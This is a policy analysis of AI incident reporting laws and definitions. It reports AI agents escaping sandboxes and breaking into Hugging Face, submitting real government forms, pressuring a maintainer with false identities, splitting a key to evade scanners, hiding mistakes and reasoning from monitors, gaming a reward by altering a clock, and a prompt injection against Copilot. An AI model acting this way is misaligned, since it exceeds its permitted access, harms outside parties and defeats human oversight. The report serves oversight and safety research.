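The results therefore depend more on the harm each set of rules requires than on the stage of development. California's law covered OpenAI's evaluation, but its threshold for harm was too high to require a report. Adding the words "training, evaluation and internal use" to the law's definition would not, alone, have changed that.

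State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener has an interest in making that claim because he is running for Congress partly on his record on AI. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the current limits, saying SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

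The state can still investigate incidents that don't meet the threshold. California's attorney general has announced an inquiry into the attack, but he could do so only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made it public. Companies also might not report incidents that qualify. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

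### What the White House has demanded

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a government website and submitted it instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself had told the government about them.

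The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created that month, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their voluntary practices the next day.

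Despite the word "must", this was only what the administration expects. Hoefer mentions no statute, definition of an incident or penalty. Developers still have reasons to comply, since the government is a large customer and has other ways to put pressure on them. But a company that did not report a failed sandbox escape would not have broken a reporting law, and a later administration could drop the demand without asking Congress.

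Some older federal and state laws apply to particular consequences of an incident. In September 2026, the news outlet CNA listed the main ones:

- Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information.
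- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

None of these would reliably produce a report on an agent's behaviour. A break-in that costs a developer little may not matter to investors, and one that exposes no personal data does not trigger the breach laws. CNA concludes that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. The investor rule could become more relevant now that Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing, but its purpose is to help people price shares, and other developers will not learn from it which safeguard failed.

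### Two bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. The bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

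Under the text in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred. This includes:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems
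- theft of model weights, and some attempted thefts
- capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or weapons development
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can substantially speed up AI research, if this could have serious security implications
- near misses that would have posed a serious risk

The near-miss clause applies only if luck, an outsider or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. Like the AI Incident Database's rule for near harm, it excludes cases in which the developer's last safeguard worked. The first clause might still cover such a case, because an attempt to get around a safeguard is reportable even if it fails.

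The bill's exception for evaluations is also narrower than California's. A developer could leave behaviour out of its incident reports only if a test designed to elicit that behaviour was the sole cause, the model was not yet in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment.

Under these rules, OpenAI might have had to file a report well before the attack. An internal team noticed agents' forbidden internet access around May 26, so a report would have been due around June 2, more than five weeks before agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the company did not "know" what one team had seen, because its incident leaders were unaware of it. That argument would have been much weaker after July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over the package service. A report on that discovery would have been due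 on July 12, the second day of the attack.

Commerce would keep the reports out of public records but would have to tell congressional leaders about urgent ones within 48 hours. The penalty could reach $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The bill would also restrict the use of reports against the companies that file them, a form of safe harbour.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. The bill uses California's four kinds of incident but would count theft of model weights and loss of control of a model even if no one were killed or injured. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The bill keeps California's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception.

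The bill does not define "loss of control", and removing the injury condition makes its meaning much more important. The term would surely cover seven hundred agents attacking another company, but it might also cover a single agent that opens a web page it was told to avoid. In that case, large developers could be filing reports every day.

The table applies the two state laws and the two bills to five events. The answers for the AI Incident Reporting Act assume that Commerce has chosen to cover the model. All the answers are interpretations of the texts, and apart from California's decision on Hugging Face, no authority has confirmed them.

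| Event | California and New York | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | No, according to California officials | Probably, as unauthorised access | Probably, as loss of control |
| A thief copies an unreleased model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model submits visa applications on a live website instead of a practice form | No | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
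| A model deceives its monitor in a test designed to elicit deception | No | Only if the model is already in use or would probably do something similar there | No |
| A reversed reward trains a model to write obscene text | No | No | No |

None of these texts covers the last event, in which people mistakenly rewarded a behavior and the model learned it. Commerce could add new categories under the AI Incident Reporting Act, but only for matters related to serious harm. Developers would still not have to report engineers' ordinary errors.

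Neither bill is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. The office of his co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, said the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it passes, federal rules may therefore replace the state duties, so the final wording of the federal definition matters even to people who are content with California's definition.

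California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal standards instead, but it violates state law if it fails to meet them. In principle, a state could use this to give voluntary federal guidance legal force for developers that opt in.

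### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

California's decision on Hugging Face is the better evidence of gaps in the existing reporting regimes, since it shows that a serious and well-documented attack fell outside the duty to report. GovAI also infers gaps from the fact that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from companies' announcements, breached firms, independent researchers and government testers. That proves little on its own, because reports to California are confidential and the public would not have heard about them anyway.

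The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbour arrangements.
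7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations depend on each other. California already covers unreleased models, so the second would achieve little there unless the state also lowered its threshold. The third responds to the limits on METR's investigation. OpenAI could set those limits because no law gave anyone else the power to. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers either, so OpenAI could have given the EU authorities a full account without any other developer learning from it.

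The fourth would have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI sooner. However, an agent that has taken over someone else's machine may be able to hide or remove a label, so the developer would also need to keep logs that the agent could not alter.

OpenAI has moved towards part of this position. According to the commentator Goryachev, the company asked California lawmakers on August 22 to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen its cybersecurity requirements. However, a company could monitor its models closely without reporting what it found to anyone.

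Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues against broader duties, praising SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, which leaves companies room to experiment. This is a reasonable argument against requiring reports on speculative capabilities, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would, but a weak one against requiring a report when an agent breaks into a real company.

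The burden of reporting is a better objection. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to deceive its operators. Developers may see this often, so the rule could penalise the companies that monitor their models most closely, as California's disengagement reports did. The bill requires Commerce to minimise duplication and undue burden, but lets Commerce decide how. Letting companies file one report for many similar attempts would probably solve much of the problem.

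Companies also worry about who will see the information. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry opposed the auditing and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of Obernolte's proposals. Hoefer adds that a candid report, which explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another safety team. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the report, and other developers will learn less from it.

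### Risk reports on internal use

The same laws also require summaries of risk assessments, which are easy to confuse with incident reports. Every three months, large developers in California must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may set another reasonable schedule if they tell Cal OES in writing. New York will require the same, except that its office must agree to any other schedule. The summaries are confidential in both states.

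A developer files an incident report only after an event that meets the threshold. A risk report is due even if nothing has gone wrong, and it explains why the developer believes its internal use of a model is safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The guide offers a single format for the California and New York laws and the EU's Code of Practice, all of which address internal use.

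The format covers misbehaviour by the AI itself and misuse by insiders. For each threat, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. Before the July attack, a report on OpenAI's agents might have covered their skill at exploiting software (means), the training rewards that encouraged them to probe their surroundings (motive), and the package service that connected their sandboxes to the internet (opportunity). Each was a warning sign by itself, and a good report would have presented them together.

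A bad report would have accurately described the agents' sandboxes as having no direct internet access, but left out the route the agents used to get around this. A risk report depends on what its writers have thought of, so they need a record of past incidents to check it against. The people writing the summary could have described the sandbox wrongly in good faith if they were never told that agents had been seen on the internet in May.

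California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that told the state its containment was sound, while knowing that agents had already escaped, could face a penalty for that statement even though it had no duty to report the escape.

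## Which research-stage events should be reported?

Safety researchers sometimes make models misbehave on purpose, and California's exception for tests designed to elicit deception accounts for this. Suppose a team runs 5,000 trials to find out whether a model will lie to its monitor, and the model lies in 400 of them. If developers had to report every case of misbehaviour, the team would have to file 400 reports about a successful experiment, and other developers would not learn of any failure from them.

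Requiring reports only after harm occurs outside the laboratory has the opposite problem, because it captures too little. It would have missed a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the maintainer refused and that investigators found no harm from any of the 19 actions.

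OpenAI has already had to decide which events to report. Its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation described in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It promised criteria for lesser events, and on September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six new reports. Senior safety staff still decide which cases need investigation, and OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

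### The US agencies' Key Practices

The voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers a definition instead. Its title is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new term for AI and does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order required federal agencies to use the term in official communications.

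Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one", in the National Law Review's summary.

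If testers tell a model to lie, the lie falls outside the definition because it was instructed. The case is less clear if they only give the model a motive to lie. The lie is then arguably uninstructed, and the answer depends on whether the model fooled a real safeguard or a mock one that the testers built for the experiment.

The word "implicit" matters in cases like the British one. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents broke no rule by going online, but few people would think an agent needs a written rule against deceiving a volunteer with false identities. However, people may disagree afterwards about unwritten limits.

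The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both. Other control incidents need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include moving machinery in unauthorised ways and making unauthorised payments. The agencies also include exploiting a weakness that somebody introduced by mistake, so a developer cannot dismiss an escape as human error just because an engineer left a port open.

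The ten practices cover five stages:

- Prepare (two practices): Operators give each agent only the access that its task requires, send its traffic through a monitored gateway, and assume that it will find any mistake in the setup. A run starts only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.
- Detect (two practices): Operators define what each agent may do, monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic, and keep it away from the logs. They may also plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent gets somewhere it should not.
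- Respond (two practices): Operators shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials they used, and preserve the evidence, including actions that a control rejected.
- Recover (one practice): Operators rebuild from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Report (three practices): Operators tell the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

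Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor detects it looking for a way onto the internet. The model may stop looking, or it may learn to look in ways the monitor misses. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

An organisation that reports to the government should first meet its legal duties, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA. It can then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to the two centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies ask that these voluntary reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. For the Hugging Face attack, such a report would have mentioned the impossible tasks as well as the stolen credentials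 and affected servers that a conventional security report would have listed.

### What the definition leaves out

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. A backdoored model is one that somebody has secretly altered to misbehave on a particular cue. The agencies do not count the resulting actions as control incidents, because they treat actions directed by an adversary as instructed. The Mitiga executive's TechRadar column calls this exclusion a blind spot.

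There is a reasonable argument for the exclusion, because an agent that obeys a stranger needs a different repair from one that breaks its limits unprompted, and the first case may be reportable as a cybersecurity incident anyway. But staff may not know which kind they have when they first see the damage. According to an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust and summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an investigator starts with a credential, its permissions and a list of actions, and usually does not know what the agent intended. Hugging Face was in this position when it first disclosed its intrusion. It would be more practical to base the decision to report on the action alone, and to add the cause once somebody has established it.

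The column's other main complaint is that the document neglects the people whom agents harm. Its author counts roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, yet the document mainly addresses organisations that do. The complaint is only partly fair, because the agencies do ask developers to notify anyone whose system an agent compromised, even if it was not the final target. But the document gives victims little help with their own response. It tells developers to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves victims to find and cancel the rest.

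NIST may fill some of these gaps. It is considering whether its revised incident guidance should have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It has set no deadlines.

### Four possible tests

The simplest test is whether anybody suffered harm. Victims can often confirm the harm, and few people would argue that a developer should keep such an event to itself. But the result depends heavily on luck. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the British agent's conduct and the lesson for other testers would have been the same. This test also misses early warnings, such as those that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

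A second possible test is whether an agent crossed a boundary that its operator had set. This resembles the agencies' definition, and it covers a sandbox escape even if the escape causes no damage. It also doesn't require establishing the agent's motive. SAFE, a draft industry proposal of August 2026, similarly would not let intent decide whether an event is reportable. However, the test misses cases where people set the boundary in the wrong place. It also favours careless developers, since an agent with permission to do anything cannot exceed its permission. The test would mean little unless operators recorded the boundaries before each run.

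The best way to separate research from accidents is to check whether the result was surprising given the experiment's plan. If researchers planned to provoke a lie, they don't need to report it. If an engineer reversed the reward by mistake, the resulting behavior counts as an accident because nobody planned it, even though the model did exactly what the reward encouraged. This test is harder to apply to exploratory work because researchers may have no prediction to compare with the result.

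People also get used to dangerous behaviour. By the tenth time an agent does something dangerous, laboratory staff may no longer be surprised, even though the problem is worse than it was the first time. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode partly because it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Reporting should therefore depend on whether the plan called for the event, rather than on whether anyone found it surprising.

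The last option is to require a report when a safeguard fails. This would include a monitor that stopped working while every agent behaved well, and an escape that got through two inner barriers before the outermost one stopped it. It would exclude events where there was no safeguard, so a developer with no monitor would never have to report a monitor failure. It would also exclude safeguards that staff switched off on purpose, as OpenAI did with the filters for its ExploitGym test.

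### Eight invented events

The table shows how the four tests and the agencies' definition apply to eight invented events. The answers in the last column are interpretations, because no agency has ruled on cases like these.

| Event | Harm? | Boundary crossed? | Surprise? | Safeguard failed? | Under the Key Practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers give a model a motive to lie to a mock monitor in a sealed test, and it lies | No | No | No | No | Probably nothing |
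| An agent tries to reach the internet, and a firewall blocks it | No | Attempted | Yes | No | Possibly a near miss |
| A coding error lets a grader read the model's private reasoning | None known | No | Yes | Yes | Probably nothing |
| An agent posts a company password online, and staff cancel it before anybody uses it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control incident |
| An agent obeys hidden instructions on a web page and deletes a customer's files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Excluded, as instructed |
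| An engineer mistypes an address, and an agent crashes a stranger's server as instructed | Yes | No | Yes | Only if a control should have blocked the address | Excluded, as instructed |
| A monitor stops recording for six hours, and nothing else seems to go wrong | None known | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly a near miss |
| A model passes a biology test that its developer expected it to fail | No | No | Only the result | No | Nothing |

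An error in the grader, the program or model that scores an agent's work, can deprive a developer of one of its best ways to detect misbehaviour, though it may look like the least important event in the table. Developers read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating. If the grader also sees that reasoning and rewards the model for it, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. Other developers may have the same bug and would not discover it through any harm or crossed boundary.

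The leaked password resembles a real case. An OpenAI agent published a secret access key on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while trying to obtain another team's work, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. It split the key into pieces to evade security controls. If an engineer had pasted the key there by accident, that would have been an ordinary security lapse. The company would have to cancel the key just as quickly in either case, but other developers can also learn from the agent's case that scanning for whole keys may not be enough.

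No single test gives a sensible answer for all eight events. A test based on harm would include only two of them. A test based on surprise would include everything except the provoked lie, even the biology result, which may matter a great deal for a risk assessment although nothing went wrong in the experiment.

A better rule would require a report whenever outsiders are harmed. Other events would be reportable if they departed from the written plan and involved an attempted or actual boundary crossing, a failed safeguard, or a mistake that changed what a model learned. This rule would exclude the provoked lie and the biology result but include the other six events, as well as the reversed reward that trained GPT-2 to write obscene text. But blocked attempts to reach the internet may be too common for each to receive a full report.

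### The case for near misses

A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, without the harm. After the British institute published its account, other testers could look for the same problems in their own evaluations before an agent found them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

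Advocates of near-miss reporting in other industries often cite the ratio of near misses to serious injuries. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. In 1969, Frank Bird estimated that there were 600 near misses for every serious injury. If such ratios held for AI, a database of near misses would give its users hundreds of chances to find a problem before it did serious damage.

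The ratios are weak evidence for this. Later critics could not find Heinrich's original records to check his figures. More importantly, a ratio between small and large accidents does not show that they have the same causes. A factory that prevents every cut finger may still have a boiler explosion. Similarly, a developer could stop its agents from inventing citations without making it any harder for one of them to copy its own weights.

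The number of near misses found also depends on how hard people look for them. The British tests produced 19 unauthorised actions and no known harm, so they can't provide a ratio of near misses to harmful incidents. Anthropic searched its old tests for agents that had reached the internet, but not for those that had tried and failed. A developer could not use either set of results to estimate how many near misses to expect before the next serious incident.

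A better reason to collect near misses is that they can share a cause with more serious incidents. The agents' notes in OpenAI's package service were worth reporting, however many there were, because the same service later gave agents a route to Hugging Face.

It is still hard to say where a near miss begins, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Unlike the AI Incident Database's rule, the agencies' wording could include cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, if the risk was foreseeable. It may help a laboratory to ask how many independent safeguards were left. If a firewall blocks an agent and two further barriers stand behind it, a log entry is probably enough, but it would not be if the firewall was the last barrier.

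A 2025 proposal from CSET, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, goes much further and would make it compulsory to report all incidents and near misses, regardless of severity. One argument for this is that individually trivial harms can add up to serious harm. However, people would have to write and read all of the reports.

### How many reports a training run could produce

An agent working on a long task may write a summary of its work so that it can continue from there. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI detected summaries that included instructions for the model to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. These made up 2.15% of the summaries it monitored, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

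The following calculation is illustrative, because the size of the run and the review time are invented. Suppose a training run contains one million agent tasks, each with one summary, and a person needs ten minutes to check a flagged summary:

- At the higher rate: 1,000,000 × 2.15% = 21,500 flags, or about 3,600 hours of work
- At the lower rate: 1,000,000 × 0.27% = 2,700 flags, or 450 hours of work

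The first figure is about two years of full-time work for one person, and it covers a single type of misbehaviour in a single run. If every flag were reported, a database shared by ten such developers would receive 215,000 reports, far too many to read.

Sampling solves part of this problem. A developer could check a random 1% of the 21,500 flags in about 36 hours and estimate the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points. That is accurate enough to show whether a common behaviour is a real problem.

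Reviewing a 1% sample of flags would not be enough to catch rare events. At the rate found in Anthropic's July review, a million runs would contain about 43 break-ins, and ordinary training may produce far fewer. Even if all 43 were flagged, the sample would have about a 65% chance of missing all of them. The developer therefore needs to sort flags by severity first and sample only the less serious ones.

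A database could do this with three tiers:

- Immediate individual reports, for events that affected an outsider or left an agent, a model's weights or a working credential outside the developer's control.
- Individual reports after a short investigation, for escapes that stayed inside the company, failed safeguards, and training errors such as the grader's.
- Regular totals with a random sample of examples, for frequent events such as blocked connections and misleading summaries.

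The tiers should reflect what could have happened as well as what did. OpenAI gave its highest internal priority, P0, to a type of incident in which agents shared a spreadsheet through a public website because they couldn't reach one another's files. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the agents had moved data onto the open internet to get around a fault in their environment.

OpenAI bases its publication deadlines on how much investigation a case needs. It aims to disclose a case within six business days if the case is ready, within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, and later if it needs a larger one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. This is convenient for investigators, but a serious case involving another company could become public long after a trivial one. A short provisional report, like the ones NHTSA collects from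 car companies, would avoid that delay.

Automated flags will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident. This is a sensible addition because an engineer may notice a badly designed reward that no monitor is designed to detect.

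### One incident or many

Developers, like the AI Incident Database's editors, must decide whether every repeat of a failure needs its own record. Irregular, the evaluation company that worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, said its customers' disclosures all came from one underlying issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. These disclosures could count as one incident if grouped by cause, or as several if grouped by model or organisation. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreed answer.

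ITWeb reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. Fifty-three separate reports would mostly repeat one another, but a single report that omitted the number would make a recurring failure look like an isolated event. One report per cause, with a running count and a list of affected parties, would avoid both problems.

A rise in the running count could also move an event into a higher tier. A single note from one agent to another in a package service might be counted only in a monthly total. If the number of notes rose tenfold in a week, or agents began using the service to reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in May, the developer would have to investigate and file an individual report.

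## What should a record contain, and what should it leave out?

A developer that decides to report an event individually needs a form, and many already exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents, which had between 7 and 53 fields. A long form helps the recipient judge a report quickly, but fewer people will finish it.

This trade-off is less severe inside a laboratory. An outside researcher has to type everything in, while a developer's software usually stores the model version, tools and settings of each run and could fill in those fields automatically. The bigger problem is that most existing forms are designed for finished products with users.

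### What the existing forms cover

The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has 29 fields. Perset and colleagues chose them from 88 candidates in four existing resources, one of which was a portal for product recalls. They kept ten fields because at least three of the four resources had them, and added 19 to fill gaps. Because they started from these resources, their choice of fields was bound to favour products.

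Only seven of the fields are compulsory: the title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A valid report can therefore omit the date and the name of the model. But anyone reporting the bug that reversed a reward and trained GPT-2 to write obscene text would have to choose a type of harm, presumably "other", although the bug harmed nobody outside the laboratory. Perset and colleagues expect people to adapt the list, and suggest that policymakers may want more detail on causes and remedies from those with privileged access.

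*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for CSET, proposes nine components for a compulsory scheme. One includes the safeguards that were already in place, which are missing from the OECD's list. Dixon and Frase want the scheme to cover near misses, partly because a record can show what prevented the harm, so that others can copy it. But for technical details they rely on system cards, model cards and datasheets, which usually describe a finished system, model or dataset. A model saved halfway through training will rarely have such documents.

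Longpre and colleagues designed their own form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. It covers any flaw, meaning a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, even if nobody has been harmed. It has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The first questions include whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, and the answers determine which other fields appear. A laboratory could use the same branching, so that only people reporting an event in training would see the fields about rewards.

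The table shows how some of the fields in these three templates would work for research.

| Existing field | Use for a research-stage event |
|---|---|
| How the AI system contributed (OECD) | Works unchanged, and allows several answers, such as "direct cause" and "human error" |
| Interaction of several AI systems (OECD) | Works unchanged |
| Existing safeguards (CSET) | Works if the reporter adds whether each one was switched on |
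| Steps to reproduce the problem (OECD and FLARE-AI) | Works if the developer has kept the same copy of the model |
| Name and version of the system (OECD) | Too vague for a model that is still changing |
| Size of the exposed population (CSET) | Needs replacing with the number of runs and the systems within the agent's reach |
| Breadth of deployment (OECD) | Needs replacing with the training stage, since the smallest option is a pilot project |
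| Usage rights, such as a one-time licence (OECD) | Irrelevant to most unreleased models |

A planned international standard could have the same gap. At a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, NIST presented work on ISO/IEC 25870, which would set out the data elements for reporting such incidents. By then, the project had compared existing schemes for software vulnerabilities, attacks on AI systems, medical products and unsafe consumer goods, along with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Most of these deal with products that people already use.

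### Tracing the cause

Fields in a record are more useful if they help somebody work out what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method that investigators use in aviation and other dangerous industries, tracing an accident through a chain of causes. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three classes and matches each to the evidence that would reveal it.

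| Class of cause | Examples | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Bad training data, a badly designed reward, or a fault in the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | Records of changes to the model, standing instructions, scaffolding logs |
| Context | An unclear task, too many permissions, or a web page with hidden instructions | The user's request, the material the agent read, details of each tool |
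| Cognitive error | Missing a warning, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad plan, or carrying out a good plan badly | The model's reasoning text, its responses and its actions |

The reasoning text and the record of actions can help with all three classes. The term "cognitive error" describes a fault in behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues stress that it does not imply a human-like mind.

An incident will often have a cause in each class. Ezell and colleagues apply the method to the flaw that let a crafted email extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious text (a system cause), and an attacker had put that text in an inbox Copilot could read (a contextual cause). The cognitive error is unclear. Copilot may have misidentified the attacker's text as a request from its user, or identified it as foreign and followed it anyway. These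 errors would need different fixes. Public information was not enough to tell which had happened, but the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning might have been.

The method needs some adjustment for research. Ezell and colleagues treat system causes as the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, but during training the model keeps changing. They also note that a reward can count as part of the system or as part of the task. An investigator can choose whichever class suggests a better repair, but two laboratories might then classify the same mistake differently, so a database should let reporters select more than one class.

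Even the developer may not know what caused an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. A form with space for only the most recent change would have had no room for this explanation.

### What a research record needs

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and two checkpoints of one model may behave quite differently. If the record identifies the checkpoint, investigators can test that copy and earlier ones to find out when the behaviour began. Records can also fail to identify released models. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues print, the reporter describes extracting parts of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo,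 so a search of that field for "ada" would miss the report.

A record should include the training stage because cheating in an evaluation spoils one result, but cheating that was rewarded in training may persist in later checkpoints.

Readers also need to know how the reward worked and what the grader had access to, especially whether that included the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide that reasoning. If a developer has trained a model this way, harmless-looking reasoning in the logs is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

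The record should quote the agent's instructions and state the task's intended scope, preferably from a plan written before the run. Without these, readers would struggle to tell a provoked lie from an accident, and would misjudge cases like Anthropic's break-ins, where the instructions described an offline simulation.

The field for tools and permissions should list everything the agent could access, including what it never used, because an unnecessary administrator password is also a danger in the next run. It should also list each tool's version, because a flaw may exist in only one version.

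The reporter should list which monitors were running, what they covered and when somebody last tested them. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the absence of an alarm means anything. In a separate field, the reporter should explain how the event was discovered and give dates for when it happened, when the first sign appeared and when somebody understood it. A single "date of detection" for the Hugging Face attack would hide the early sightings in May.

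The record also needs the number of comparable runs, which is the laboratory's equivalent of exposure data. The reporter should explain what counts as comparable, such as runs on the same kind of task with the same tools. Otherwise a developer could make the rate look tiny by including thousands of runs in which the agent had no way to escape.

The last field records what the developer changed afterwards and how it tested the change. For training incidents, this includes whether the developer discarded the affected checkpoint or kept training from it, because repairing a sandbox, for example, does not undo what the model already learned in it.

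Every field should allow "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise, a blank field for affected outsiders could mean either that there were none or that nobody looked. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained about missing "unknown" options, and Longpre and colleagues added them.

### An invented record: the clock

Suppose a developer is training a model to make slow programs run faster. The grader times each finished program using the clock inside the sandbox. The model learns to set the clock back while the program is running, so that the program appears to finish before it started. The reward rises as the measured time falls, so setting the clock back further increases the reward.

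| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A coding model changed its sandbox's clock to make programs look faster. Some of the changes also stopped logs from reaching the monitor. |
| Checkpoint | Earliest known case at step 9,400 of a planned 20,000. Developer paused training at step 14,200. |
| Training stage | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on programming tasks |
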